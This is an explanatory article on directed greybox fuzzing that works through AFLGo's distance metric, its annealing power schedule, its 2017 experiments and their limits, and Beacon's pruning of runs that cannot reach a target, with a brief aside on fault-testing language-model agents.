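# Directed greybox fuzzing: steering tests toward a chosen target, in programs and in AI agents

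## What it means to fuzz toward a target

Fuzzing is a method of testing software. A tool called a fuzzer runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and records the ones that make it fail. The word dates from the 1990s, when Barton Miller and his colleagues fed random input to standard UNIX tools to test their reliability. Most generated inputs are useless, but a fuzzer can try thousands of them in a second, and a failure is easy to confirm by rerunning the input that caused it.

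In directed fuzzing, a tester picks a place in the program as the target, such as a recently changed line. The fuzzer then tries to generate inputs that make the program execute the target.

Fuzzers also differ in how much information they use about what happens inside the program. A blackbox fuzzer uses none and only checks whether the program crashes on each input. A whitebox fuzzer analyses the program's logic and calculates inputs from it. In greybox fuzzing, which lies between the two, the compiler adds a few instructions to the program that record which code runs in each execution. The fuzzer uses those records to guide its choice of inputs without fully analysing the logic.

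### The greybox loop

A greybox fuzzer begins with at least one seed, an input that it keeps as a starting point for new ones. For an image library, a small valid picture will do. The fuzzer then repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. It chooses a seed. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), the fuzzer on which much later research builds, goes through its seeds in a circular queue.
2. It assigns the seed some energy, which is the number of new inputs it will make from that seed before moving on. The rule that sets the energy is the power schedule. AFL's own schedule favours seeds that are short and run fast.
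3. It mutates the seed, that is, it makes small random changes: flipping bits, adding to a number, deleting or inserting a stretch of bytes.
4. It executes the program on each new input and collects a trace, the record of the code that ran.
5. It keeps or discards the input. An input that crashes the program goes on the list of findings. One whose trace shows something new joins the seeds. The fuzzer throws the rest away.

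The check for a failure in the last step is called the oracle. A crash is a crude oracle because a program that writes a few bytes past the end of a buffer often keeps running normally. So testers tend to compile the program with a checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program at the first illegal read or write.

"Something new" normally means new coverage: a branch in the code that no earlier input took. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a textbook chapter with runnable code, shows what this rewards. Its sample function compares the first four characters of the input with "bad!", one at a time, and raises an error only if all four match. Four printable characters drawn at random would match about once in 81 million tries. Starting from the seed "good", a blackbox fuzzer made 30,000 inputs and covered two of the function's statements. A greybox fuzzer with the same budget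 covered four, and along the way it had kept "bo", "baof" and "bad4u" as seeds. Each of these has one more correct character than the one before, so the fuzzer never had to guess more than one character at a time. (In that run it had still not guessed the last.)

Energy also matters, even on so small a function. The chapter uses "energy" to mean a seed's chance of being chosen next, which differs slightly from AFL's count of new inputs but serves the same purpose. In another run of 10,000 inputs, with equal energy for every seed, 6,581 inputs took the shallowest path and 62 took the deepest. When the power schedule gave more energy to seeds on rarely used paths, 219 inputs took the deepest path.

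However, coverage guidance rewards every new branch equally, whether it is in a help message or in the code that checks passwords. *SoK*, a survey of directed fuzzers by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), cites a finding that only 3% of the source files in the Firefox browser contained vulnerabilities. If that figure is roughly typical, a fuzzer that treats all code alike spends most of its time on code that has no vulnerabilities.

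### A ten-line program

To say that one input comes nearer to a target than another, one needs some map of the program. Here is a program small enough to map by hand:

```
 1  main(m):
 2      if length(m) > 1:
 3          parse(m)
 4  parse(m):
 5      if m[0] == "H":
 6          reply(m)
 7      else:
 8          log(m)
 9  reply(m):
10      write m[1] zeros into a 64-byte buffer
```

The input `m` is a string of bytes. If it has at least two bytes, `main` passes it to `parse`, which looks at the first byte and calls either `reply` or the library function `log`. The bug is in line 10, where the program takes the second byte as a number and writes that many zeros into a buffer without checking that they fit. The character "0" has the code 48, so the input "H0" writes 48 zeros, which fit. The character "i" has the code 105, so "Hi" writes 41 zeros past the end of the buffer.

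Both inputs reach line 10, meaning that they execute the target code. Only "Hi" triggers the bug, because triggering also requires producing the state in which the bug shows.

A basic block is a stretch of code with one way in and one way out, so its instructions always run in order. In this program, lines 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 each form a block. A control-flow graph has the blocks of a single function as its nodes, with an edge wherever control can pass from one block to another. In the graph for `parse`, edges lead from block 5 to blocks 6 and 8. A call graph has functions as its nodes and calls as its edges. Here `main` calls `parse`, which calls `reply` and `log`. Compilers can extract both graphs without running the program, but the graphs may be incomplete. For example, an edge may be missing when the program chooses which function to call only at run time, as it does with function pointers.

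The trace records which of the possible paths through the graphs an execution took. On "ok" the trace is blocks 2, 3, 5, 8. On "H0" it is 2, 3, 5, 6, 10. On "Hi" it is the same as on "H0", up to the overflow. The blocks alone therefore don't distinguish the harmless "H0" from the harmful "Hi", and "Hi" gives a fuzzer that already has "H0" no new information apart from the crash.

### Aiming the loop

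*Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique along with AFLGo, a tool built into AFL. They define directed fuzzing as generating inputs that can reach a given set of program locations. The fuzzing loop stays the same, but the fuzzer also computes a distance from each trace, a number meant to measure how far the run was from the target, and the power schedule gives more energy to seeds with smaller distances. If the target is line 10, a seed that reaches the comparison in line 5 should have a smaller distance than a one-byte seed that stops at line 2, so the fuzzer should mutate it more.

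AFLGo uses coverage and distance to the target for different purposes. Coverage still decides which inputs become seeds, while distance influences how many new inputs the fuzzer generates from each seed.

The Fuzzing Book tests this on a maze in which every tile is a function. The letters U, D, L and R in the input move a marker, and the target is the function for the goal tile. An ordinary greybox fuzzer made 20,000 inputs and kept 1,359 seeds, none of which solved the maze. A first schedule that favoured small distances also failed. A second, which rescaled each seed's distance between the smallest and the largest found so far, ended with 546 solutions among 3,238 seeds. These results don't show much, because they are single runs on a toy program and inputs take the path to the goal least often. The Fuzzing Book notes that a schedule favouring rarely used paths would therefore probably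 also do much better than the ordinary one. The first schedule's failure is perhaps more instructive, because it shows that having a distance is not enough and that a good deal depends on how the fuzzer turns it into energy.

Böhme and colleagues had four uses in mind. The first is patch testing, where the targets are the changed statements. Their example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let an attacker read private data from a server's memory. A change of a little over 500 lines introduced it on New Year's Eve 2011, in a code base of almost half a million lines, and nobody detected it for two years. Fuzzing the whole library to check that change would have wasted nearly all the effort on unchanged code.

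Crash reproduction starts from a failure on a user's machine. The crash report usually contains the stack trace, which lists the functions that were active when the program failed, but leaves out the file that caused the failure because it may be private. The developers set the functions in the stack trace as targets, and the fuzzer searches for an input that makes the program fail in the same way.

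Directed fuzzing can also check warnings from static-analysis tools, which look for possible bugs in code without running it. The tester sets the flagged line as the target. An input that triggers the bug confirms the warning, but the bug may still exist if the search finds nothing. In information-flow detection, the tester sets two kinds of target, the places where a program handles private data and the places where data become visible outside the program, to find executions that leak private data.

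### Solving for the path instead

Before AFLGo, the usual tool for all four uses was directed symbolic execution, a whitebox technique. A symbolic executor runs the program with unknowns in place of concrete input values. At each branch that depends on an unknown, it uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to determine which directions are possible. The conditions along a path together form a path constraint. For line 10 of the small program, the constraint is that `m` has more than one byte and that the first is "H". Any solution is an input that reaches the line, so the executor doesn't have to guess one. If the constraint also requires the second byte to exceed 64, any solution triggers the bug.

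In *Directed symbolic execution*, Ma, Khoo and colleagues call the task of finding a path that some real input can follow to a given line "line reachability". They point out that this is as hard as the much more general problem of finding a way to bring about an arbitrary program state, because the line can be behind a condition that tests anything about the state.

Symbolic executors need a rule for what to explore first because even a small program can have many paths. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a short loop that reads command-line arguments has 93 paths after five rounds, and only one of them reaches the faulty line. One of the strategies they propose also uses distance, always continuing from the state with the shortest route to the target in the graph. On that loop, it leads directly to the faulty line. They also constructed a program on which it fails. The target sits inside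 a function that the main loop can call with any number from 0 to 999, but only 7 leads to the target, and every other value causes an infinite loop. The strategy takes the shortest route, which calls the function immediately with 0, and gets stuck. On six real programs, it did extremely well in many cases but could fail badly in others. The best performer on average combined ordinary forward search with a search that starts at the target's function and works back through its callers. *Multi-Pass Targeted Dynamic Symbolic Execution* (Yavuz, 2024) also works backward from the target.

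Two tools from before 2017 are the most important points of comparison. Katch, described in *KATCH* (2013), tests patches. It takes the existing test input that comes closest to the changed code, finds the branch where that input turns away from it, reverses the condition there, and has the solver compute the bytes to change. Starting from the input "ok" in the small program, it would reverse the comparison in line 5 and obtain an "H" in one step. *KATCH* reports applying the tool to patches from nineteen GNU utilities, covering a total of about six years across all projects.

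*BugRedux*, by Jin and Orso, reproduces crashes by giving a symbolic executor an ordered list of statements to pass through on the way to the failure. According to Georgia Tech's page on the tool, a distance heuristic picks which states to try first for each intermediate goal. Jin and Orso tested it on 16 failures in 14 programs, with four kinds of recorded data. The call stack, which is what ordinary crash reports contain, was typically not enough, but with the sequence of function calls the tool recreated all 16 failures. The complete trace held the most information but was not the most useful, so evidently the choice of waypoints matters and adding more does not always help.

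Symbolic execution and directed greybox fuzzing can both use distance to the target, but symbolic execution tries to reach it by solving constraints, while greybox fuzzing tries to reduce the distance by trial and error. Solving constraints is precise but slow. Böhme and colleagues write that a greybox fuzzer can execute several orders of magnitude more inputs in the time symbolic execution takes to produce one. Solvers may also lack support for parts of a language, such as floating-point arithmetic. But a solver can easily satisfy a condition that only one value in four billion meets, whereas random mutation is very unlikely to do so unless the fuzzer can use the trace to reward partial progress.

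### From a line of code to the outcome of a run

Even in ordinary programs, the target can be a kind of behaviour, such as excessive memory use, with no fixed location in the code. Wang and colleagues count fuzzers that pursue such targets as directed. This wider definition makes it reasonable to ask whether directed fuzzing can also apply to systems whose important decisions do not appear in their code.

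A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and lets the model act through tools. The model outputs a tool call, such as a web search or a file deletion, and the program carries it out and returns the result. The model then selects the next step. An agent run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops, and its trace is the record of tool calls and results. A fault is a disturbance that a tester puts into the agent's environment, such as a tool error, a delay or stale data. Suppose an agent must remove unused accounts from a customer database, and the tester makes the activity log return last month's entries. The agent may then delete an account whose owner started using it again last week. This mistaken deletion is an outcome, a property of the whole run or of the state it leaves behind, not of any single line of code.

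To target such an outcome the way AFLGo targets a line of code, a search for faults would need to estimate how close a harmless run came to the deletion. It couldn't count steps on a control-flow graph, because there isn't one for the model's decisions.

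## Distance to a code location and how AFLGo spends effort by it

AFLGo measures distance by counting steps on an ordinary program's graphs, and it does this before fuzzing starts. The tester has to compile the program twice (mem2019, 2021, a walk-through of AFLGo's source code). The first compilation extracts the call graph and the control-flow graphs. A separate tool then computes each basic block's distance to the target, and the second compilation builds these distances into the program. During fuzzing, the program only has to add up the distances of the blocks it passes through.

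### Distance between functions

The function distance is the number of edges on the shortest path from one function to another in the call graph. Line 10 of the ten-line program is in `reply`, so `reply` has distance 0, `parse` has distance 1 and `main` has distance 2. No path leads from `log` to `reply`, so the distance of `log` is undefined.

Often a tester wants several targets at once, such as all the changed lines of a patch. AFLGo then has to turn a function's distances to the target functions into one number. Böhme and colleagues call this number the harmonic mean, but the formula they print is the reciprocal of a sum of reciprocals:

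```
distance = 1 / (1/d1 + 1/d2 + ... + 1/dn)
```

Here d1 to dn are the distances to the n target functions that the function can reach. A true harmonic mean would be n times as large. With targets at distances 1 and 3, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. With two targets at distance 2, it gives 1. The ordinary mean is 2 in both cases, and Böhme and colleagues didn't use it because they wanted to distinguish a function that is close to one target from a function halfway to both.

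The missing n affects the ranking only between functions that can reach different numbers of targets. Suppose a function can reach only one target, at distance 1, so its own distance is 1. If it could also reach a second target at distance 3, the printed formula would lower its distance to 3/4, whereas a true harmonic mean would raise it to 1.5. The printed formula therefore favours functions that lead to more targets, which probably suits a fuzzer that searches for all its targets at once.

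### Distance from a block

Next, AFLGo gives each basic block a distance, by one of three rules:

1. A target block has distance 0.
2. A block that calls a function from which the program can get to a target function has 10 times that function's distance. If the block calls several such functions, the smallest distance counts.
3. For any other block, AFLGo looks at the blocks in the same function that fall under rule 2. For each of them, it adds the number of edges leading there to that block's own distance. It then combines the sums with the reciprocal formula above.

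In the ten-line program, block 10 is the target and has distance 0. Block 6 calls `reply`, whose function distance is 0, so block 6 also has distance 10 × 0 = 0, even though the program has not yet executed the target at that point. Block 5 is one edge away from block 6 and has distance 1. Block 3 calls `parse`, whose function distance is 1, so block 3 has distance 10 × 1 = 10. Block 2 is one edge before block 3 and has distance 11. Block 8 calls only `log` and has no path to block 6, so the rules give it no distance.

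The factor of 10, which Böhme and colleagues call c, roughly accounts for the blocks inside the functions that the program still has to pass through. It is too large for this program, where only three steps lead from block 3 to block 10 (into `parse`, to block 6, into `reply`), but too small for others. *G-Fuzz* (2024), which describes a directed fuzzer for the container sandbox gVisor, counts up to 162 blocks in a single gVisor function. *HF-DGF* (2025) makes the related objection that the call graph omits what happens inside a function. `parse` would have distance 1 whether it called `reply` in its first line or only after a hundred checks.

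AFLGo uses this approximation to save time. A very early version joined the graphs of all functions into one large graph and measured the real path lengths. Building the graph took several hours, and computing the distances could take several more. For n functions with m blocks each, the work grows with n²m² on the joined graph, but with n² + nm² if the tool handles the call graph and each function's graph separately. For 1,000 functions of 20 blocks each, these formulas give 400 million and 1.4 million. Böhme and colleagues report that the preparation now takes a few minutes.

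The printed reciprocal formula can give a block a smaller distance than the blocks that follow it on the way to the target. Suppose a branch leads to two blocks that each call a function at distance 1, so each block has distance 10. The branch is one edge before both, so its distance is 1 / (1/11 + 1/11) = 5.5. The formula therefore counts a step from the branch to either block as a move away from the target, even though both steps lead toward it. A true harmonic mean would give the branch a distance of 11. Böhme and colleagues warn that AFLGo may not implement the technique exactly as they present it, so the tool may not have this fault.

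### Distance of a seed

A seed's distance is the arithmetic mean of the distances of all the blocks in its trace. To compute it, AFLGo needs only 16 extra bytes of shared memory, eight for the running total of the distances and eight for the number of blocks. After each execution, the fuzzer divides the total by the number of blocks.

Seed distances are hard to compare between programs, because one program may have values around 5 and another around 500. AFLGo therefore rescales them between the smallest and the largest distance among the seeds found so far:

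```
normalised distance = (seed distance - smallest) / (largest - smallest)
```

For three seeds of the ten-line program, the results are:

| Seed | Trace | Block distances | Seed distance | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 2 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| "ok" | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 11, 10, 1, none | 7.33 | 0.44 |
| "H0" | 2, 3, 5, 6, 10 | 11, 10, 1, 0, 0 | 4.4 | 0 |

The order is right because "a" fails at the first check, "ok" fails at the second, and "H0" reaches the target. "H0" has a seed distance of 4.4, not 0, because the mean includes all the blocks on the way. The input "Hi", which triggers the bug, has the same trace and so the same distance.

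A normalised distance of 0 only means that no other seed is nearer to the target. Before the fuzzer found "H0", "ok" was the nearest seed, so its normalised distance was 0. After the fuzzer found "H0", the normalised distance of "ok" rose to 0.44, although neither "ok" nor the program had changed.

For "ok", the table leaves block 8 out of the mean, but sources differ on how AFLGo treats such blocks. *FGo* (2023), which describes a later directed fuzzer, calls their distance undefined, while *BullsEye* (Ralli and Coppa, 2026) calls it infinite. If it were infinite, "ok" would rank behind "a", although it got further. The simplified version in The Fuzzing Book gives functions without a path to the target a distance of 65,535, so one such function outweighs everything else in the mean. The AFLGo developers' instructions mention an option to instrument only "basic blocks with distance values",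 which suggests that some blocks in the actual tool have none.

### Simulated annealing

A fuzzer that always mutated the seed nearest the target would often get stuck. Böhme and colleagues give an example with two seeds. The first is nearer to the target in the graph, but no input can follow the short path from there. The second is on a longer path that inputs can follow, so its mutations are more likely to reach the target. The fuzzer can't detect this difference in advance, so it needs some exploration, mutating many different seeds to discover new paths, before it moves to exploitation and concentrates on the seeds that look nearest.

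To move from one to the other, AFLGo borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method named after the slow cooling of metal. The method moves between candidate solutions, always accepting a better one and sometimes accepting a worse one, with a probability that depends on a number called the temperature. While the temperature is high, the search can leave a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. As the temperature falls, the search accepts worse candidates less often, until it accepts only better ones.

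AFLGo doesn't go from one candidate to another in this way. It keeps all its seeds and uses the temperature to decide how much distance should influence their energy. (For this reason it isn't obvious that the theoretical guarantee of simulated annealing, that the search approaches the best solutions in the long run, carries over.)

The temperature T starts at 1, and the usual rule is to multiply it by a constant α at every step, so that after k steps T = α^k. Typical values of α are between 0.8 and 0.99. A tester, however, thinks in hours and not in steps. AFLGo therefore asks for a time tx, the time to exploitation, at which the temperature should have fallen to 0.05. The number of steps this takes follows from α^k = 0.05, which gives k = log(0.05) / log(α). If the steps are spread evenly over time, the fuzzer has made t/tx of them at time t, and the temperature is

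```
T = α^( (t/tx) · log(0.05)/log(α) ) = 0.05^(t/tx) = 20^(-t/tx)
```

The constant α cancels out, so the tester only has to choose tx. For a seed with normalised distance d, AFLGo then computes

```
p = (1 - d) · (1 - T) + 0.5 · T
```

This is a weighted average of the seed's nearness to the target, 1 − d, and a neutral value of 0.5 that is the same for all seeds. T starts at 1, where only the neutral value counts, and gradually falls toward 0, where only nearness counts.

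Böhme and colleagues call p the energy. The number of new inputs also depends on AFL's own schedule. AFLGo multiplies the energy from that schedule by the factor

```
factor = 2^( 10 · (p - 0.5) )
```

Substituting p and simplifying gives a form that is easier to read:

```
factor = 2^( 10 · (1 - T) · (0.5 - d) )
```

A seed halfway between the nearest and the farthest (d = 0.5) gets the same energy as in AFL, whatever the value of T. Nearer seeds get more energy and farther ones get less, and the difference from AFL grows as T falls. At the limits, the nearest seed gets 32 times its AFL energy and the farthest gets 1/32.

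Suppose tx is 40 minutes and 10 minutes have passed. Then T = 20^(-1/4), or about 0.47. For the farthest seed p is 0.24 and the factor 2^(-2.64), so it gets about 0.16 of its usual energy. For the nearest seed p is 0.76 and the factor 2^(2.64), about 6.2. The nearest seed's factor is thus already 39 times that of the farthest, with three quarters of the time to exploitation still to come. Here are the factors for the three seeds of the ten-line program, supposing that the fuzzer found no others:

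| Time (tx = 40 min) | Temperature | "a" (d = 1) | "ok" (d = 0.44) | "H0" (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 min | 0.47 | 0.16 | 1.23 | 6.2 |
| 20 min | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.35 | 14.7 |
| 40 min | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 26.9 |
| 80 min | 0.0025 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 31.7 |

There is no general rule for choosing tx. In two of their experiments, Böhme and colleagues set tx to 20 hours for runs of at most 24 hours and to 7 hours for runs of at most 8. The developers' instructions for AFLGo use 45 minutes for a run of about an hour. All three settings leave most of the time to exploration, which matters a lot when interpreting the results.

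### The experiments of 2017

Böhme and colleagues compared AFLGo with the leading tools of the time. For patch testing, they compared it with Katch on two collections of GNU tools from Katch's benchmark: Diffutils, which compares files, and Binutils, which handles compiled programs. They left out a third, Findutils, because it can delete arbitrary files, and AFLGo executes the program whereas Katch only interprets it. The patches came from 356 commits and contained 810 changed blocks that the existing tests didn't cover. Both tools started from the same seeds and had 10 or 15 minutes per target, but AFLGo ran on one processor core and Katch on four.

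AFLGo covered 223 of the 810 blocks, 13% more than Katch's 198. Only 139 blocks were covered by both, so together the tools covered 282, which is 42% more than Katch alone. The small overlap fits the trade-off between Katch's constraint solving and AFLGo's quick guessing. Many of the blocks that neither tool covered were impossible to reach on the test machine, for example because they were meant for another operating system.

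In the same experiment, AFLGo found 4 of the 7 bugs that Katch had found and 13 that nobody had reported. Böhme and colleagues attribute 12 of the 13 to the choice of targets, because seven had a target in the crash's stack trace and the other five were near a target. This suggests that targeting helped, but they didn't run plain AFL on the same patches, and it might have found the same bugs.

The crash reproduction experiment compared AFLGo with BugRedux on BugRedux's benchmark. Only nine of the original cases were available, and two of these lacked a usable stack trace. On the remaining seven, AFLGo reproduced six crashes and BugRedux two. AFLGo needed less than 10 minutes for four of its six and about four hours for the other two. The crash it missed requires two input files, and AFLGo can generate only one. Both tools received just the functions in the stack trace. This is realistic but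 puts BugRedux at a disadvantage, since Jin and Orso had already found that it typically needs more than that.

Böhme and colleagues also integrated AFLGo into OSS-Fuzz, Google's platform for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and aimed it at recent changes in seven projects, where it found 26 bugs. Including the 13 from the patch benchmark, they report 39 bugs, 17 of which received a number in the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities.

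Some of these bugs show why it is useful to aim a fuzzer at a patch. AFLGo targeted the 50 most recent commits in the XML library LibXML2, and two of the four bugs it found there came from incomplete fixes. Developers had fixed one of them in the code that handles HTML names but not in the code that handles XML names. In Libming, a library for Flash files, AFLGo crashed the patched version with the same stack trace as the bug the patch was supposed to fix.

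In *AFLGo*, Böhme (2017) announced the tool on the mailing list for AFL users. Konstantin Serebryany, who worked on OSS-Fuzz, was not convinced that the 26 bugs showed much about direction. He replied that OSS-Fuzz did not cover three of the projects, that it might already have found the bugs in three others and kept them private, and that plain AFL can also find a great many bugs. Böhme agreed, and wrote that both fuzzers find the same bugs given enough time, but AFLGo finds them sooner.

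### What the Heartbleed result shows

AFLGo, aimed at the commit that introduced Heartbleed, triggered the flaw after 19 minutes and 19 seconds on average over 30 runs, with a median of about 17 minutes. Katch did not find it in 24 hours. Böhme and colleagues ran Katch only once because it is deterministic, whereas AFLGo's results depend on chance.

In this experiment the time to exploitation was 20 hours. AFLGo found the bug after 19 minutes and 19 seconds on average, when t/tx was 0.016 and the temperature was still 0.953. At that temperature, the formula above multiplies the energy of the nearest possible seed by 1.18 and that of the farthest by 0.85. Both factors are closer to 1 earlier in the run, so distance never changed a seed's energy by more than about 18% before AFLGo found the bug in an average run. The paper does not include this calculation.

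Such small differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 19 minutes and more than a day. AFLGo generates several thousand inputs per second and uses coverage to decide which to keep. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for fast execution with coverage guidance than for distance. Böhme wrote on the mailing list that the beginning of AFLGo "is pretty much AFL".

A time for plain AFL on Heartbleed would show how much AFLGo's annealing schedule helps, but Böhme and colleagues don't report one. Serebryany wrote that he had tested AFL and it found the bug in less than a minute. He used its persistent mode, which tests many inputs in one process instead of starting a new process for each. Another user on the list ran AFL for an hour and 48 minutes without a crash, then found the bug in a little over five minutes with a setup from a training course. These are anecdotes from different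 machines, but they suggest that how a tester connects the fuzzer to OpenSSL can matter more than the annealing schedule.

### AFLGo against AFL

In another experiment, Böhme and colleagues compared AFLGo directly with AFL on ten known vulnerabilities in LibPNG, an image library, and Binutils. The targets were the functions in each bug's stack trace. Each fuzzer had 20 runs of at most 8 hours per bug, and AFLGo's time to exploitation was 7 hours. They measured how long each fuzzer took to trigger the bug (the time to exposure) and counted a run without success as 8 hours. They conclude that AFLGo is 3 to 11 times faster on LibPNG and usually 1.5 to 2 times faster on Binutils. Their effect-size measure averages 0.66 over the ten bugs, which means a random AFLGo run beats a random AFL run about two times out of three.

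The next table lists the average times. Its last column, again calculated from the formula rather than measured, gives the largest factor that any seed could have had at AFLGo's average time.

| Vulnerability | AFLGo | AFL | Speed-up | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibPNG 2011-2501 | 6 min | 18 min | 2.81 | 1.16 |
| LibPNG 2011-3328 | 40 min | 3 h | 4.48 | 2.4 |
| LibPNG 2015-8540 | 26 s | 4 min 34 s | 10.66 | 1.01 |
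| Binutils 2016-4487 | 2 min | 4 min | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Binutils 2016-4488 | 11 min | 17 min | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Binutils 2016-4489 | 3 min | 7 min | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| Binutils 2016-4490 | 1 min 33 s | 59 s | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| Binutils 2016-4491 | 6 h 38 min | 5 h 46 min | 0.85 | 26 |
| Binutils 2016-4492 | 9 min | 16 min | 1.92 | 1.24 |
| Binutils 2016-6131 | 5 h 53 min | 7 h 19 min | 1.24 | 24 |

AFLGo's greatest speed-up over AFL, almost 11 times, is on a bug it found after 26 seconds. By then, the schedule could have changed a seed's energy by only about 1%. If the tool worked as the formulas describe, distance can hardly explain this result, so some other difference between the two fuzzers or their setups must be responsible. Böhme and colleagues play down the one bug that AFL found faster, in about a minute, saying that outside influences are not negligible on such a short time scale. That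 seems fair, but it also applies to the bug AFLGo found in 26 seconds.

On two Binutils bugs, the search lasted long enough for distance to have a strong influence. For 2016-4491, AFLGo succeeded in 5 of 20 runs and AFL in 7. For 2016-6131, AFLGo succeeded in 6 and AFL in 2. Neither difference is statistically significant. The strongest evidence that distance helps is probably LibPNG 2011-3328, though it is only one bug. AFLGo took 40 minutes to AFL's three hours, and by then the nearest seed could have had almost six times the factor of the farthest.

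This experiment mostly measured the phase in which AFLGo hardly uses distance, so it doesn't show that distance is useless. A better test would have set a much shorter time to exploitation, or included bugs that take days to find. Serebryany similarly noted on the mailing list that nobody had compared the two fuzzers over months of computing time. He suggested two OpenSSL bugs that had taken many years of processor time to discover, and asked whether AFLGo could find them sooner.

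### Where the distance is misleading

Even with a better test, one weakness of the distance is that it takes the mean over the whole trace. Ralli and Coppa object that the mean treats every executed block equally, including blocks that don't affect whether the program reaches the target.

A small change to the ten-line program shows how this can go wrong. Suppose messages now arrive compressed, and `main` has to unpack them before line 2. A new first block checks whether there is more than one byte to unpack. If there is, the program passes through ten more blocks in a row, with distances from 21 down to 12, before reaching line 2. If not, it goes directly to line 2. A one-byte message passes through two blocks, with distances 12 and 11, so its mean is 11.5. A message that unpacks to "H0" reaches the target, but it passes through sixteen blocks and its mean is 12.4. AFLGo would rank the one-byte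 message as nearer, even though it stops at line 2, because the unpacking blocks that the other message must pass through raise its mean.

*Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) gives a similar example, in which averaging leads AFLGo to prefer the wrong one of two seeds. The example uses a harmonic mean over the trace, whereas Böhme and colleagues specify the arithmetic mean. Later fuzzers try to avoid the problem by averaging only over selected blocks.

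Missing edges can also leave blocks without a distance. If `parse` called `reply` through a function pointer, the call graph would have no edge between them. `parse` and `main` would then seem to have no path to the target, so blocks 2, 3, 5 and 6 would have no distance. Only inputs that already reach line 10 would get a distance, so it could not guide the fuzzer there.

This is common in real programs. Böhme and colleagues reported that more than half of the changed blocks in the Katch benchmark were reachable only through indirect calls or jumps. *G-Fuzz* found that only about 5% of calls in gVisor are indirect, but a few missing edges in the wrong place can cut off a large part of a program. Böhme wrote that his team tried to add the missing edges by recording which calls occurred when the existing tests ran, but gave up because it took too long. *AFLGopher* (2025) instead uses function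 types to determine which functions an indirect call could reach. This method misses no possible call but includes some that never happen, so it may replace missing paths with false ones.

False paths matter because the distance ignores whether any input can actually follow a path. Serebryany asked what happens if the shortest path is impossible, since giving less energy to the longer paths would then make things worse. Böhme answered that simulated annealing handles this because the fuzzer explores the other paths before distance becomes important. That helps only if exploration gets far enough before the time to exploitation has passed. After that, if the nearest seed is on an impossible path, it has more than 700 times the factor of the farthest seed and keeps this advantage until the fuzzer finds a nearer seed.

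Ralli and Coppa add that the schedule uses one clock for the whole search. If the fuzzer discovers an important branch late, say after six hours with a time to exploitation of seven, the temperature is already below 0.08, and the code behind that branch never gets its own exploration phase. They also point out that the distance doesn't measure how close an input comes to satisfying a condition. In the ten-line program, "I0" and "z0" both fail the comparison with "H" in line 5 and have the same trace, so they have the same distance, even though "I" is one bit flip away from "H" and "z" is three.

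## Discarding runs that cannot reach the target

AFLGo gives more energy to seeds closer to the target, but it still executes every new input to the end, and most of those executions never reach it. *BEACON* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) examined AFLGo's 24-hour runs on four known vulnerabilities and found that more than 95% of the executions missed the target in each case. Two of the four were CVE-2016-4491 and CVE-2016-6131, the Binutils bugs that were slow to reproduce in Böhme and colleagues' comparison of AFLGo with AFL.

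Instead of ranking seeds by their distance to the target, a fuzzer can prune, which means stopping a run as soon as it is certain that the run can't reach the target. Mistakes in pruning are more serious than mistakes in ranking. If AFLGo ranks a good seed last, the seed still gets some energy and the search only becomes slower. If a pruning tool stops a run that would have reached the target, it will stop every similar run too, and the fuzzer may never reach the target. Pruning therefore needs either a proof that the run can't reach the target or some way to recover from errors.

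How much time pruning saves depends on how much of the run is left. In the ten-line program, a run on "ok" can't reach line 10 once it enters block 8, but stopping it there saves only one call to `log`. Huang and colleagues describe a case, simplified from a real bug, where pruning saves more. The program reads a type and two lengths, spends a long time processing the data, and then crashes if the type is 5 and the lengths add up to less than 42. Those values are fixed before the processing starts, so a check at that point can stop runs that won't crash and save nearly all of their time.

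Ranking and pruning can also be combined. In *Targeted Greybox Fuzzing with Static Lookahead Analysis* (2019), Wüstholz and Christakis propose an analysis that searches an input's path for a point after which no continuation can reach the target. A pruning tool needs this kind of proof to discard a run, but their fuzzer uses it to divide its effort among inputs.

### Working backward from the target

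Beacon, the tool that Huang and colleagues built, analyses the program before fuzzing to work out which values can't lead to the target. Their example, slightly rearranged, is this:

```
read w, x, y, z, u
v = a value computed from u
if x < 20:
    w = w - 15
else:
    w = -w + 15
if z < 2*y and v < 60 and x < 40 and v == y - x and w > 10:
    target
```

In an ordinary fuzzer, a run continues to the last condition even if `w` will be too small to pass it. Working backward from that condition shows which starting values will fail. The condition requires `w` to be above 10. The first branch subtracts 15 from `w`, so on that branch `w` must start above 25. The second branch changes `w` to −w + 15, so there `w` must start below 5. If `w` starts anywhere from 5 to 25, the run can't reach the target on either branch, and Beacon aborts it as soon as `w` has its value.

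The exact result of such a calculation is the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition at a given point in the program that guarantees that the run will reach the target. The calculation starts at the target with the condition "true" and moves backward by two main rules. At a test, it adds the test to the condition. At an assignment, it replaces the variable in the condition with the expression that the program assigns to it. Just before the first `if` in the example, this gives:

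```
z < 2*y  and  v < 60  and  x < 40  and  v == y - x
and  ( (x < 20 and w > 25)  or  (x >= 20 and w < 5) )
```

With the weakest precondition, Beacon could stop exactly the runs that would miss the target. However, no algorithm can compute it for every program. Even where one can, the number of alternatives may double at each branch, and reasoning about relations such as `z < 2*y` normally takes a constraint solver, which is slow.

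Huang and colleagues therefore compute a necessary condition, which holds in every run that reaches the target but may also hold in runs that don't. One such condition is that `w` is below 5 or above 25. If `w` and `x` both start at 30, the run passes this check but then takes the second branch, where `w` becomes −15, and misses the target. Letting it continue wastes some time but does no other harm. Every simplification in Beacon's analysis is meant to err toward keeping runs that miss the target rather than discarding runs that would reach it.

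### Intervals

Beacon keeps its analysis fast by representing each variable's possible values as intervals. During fuzzing, it only has to compare variables with constants.

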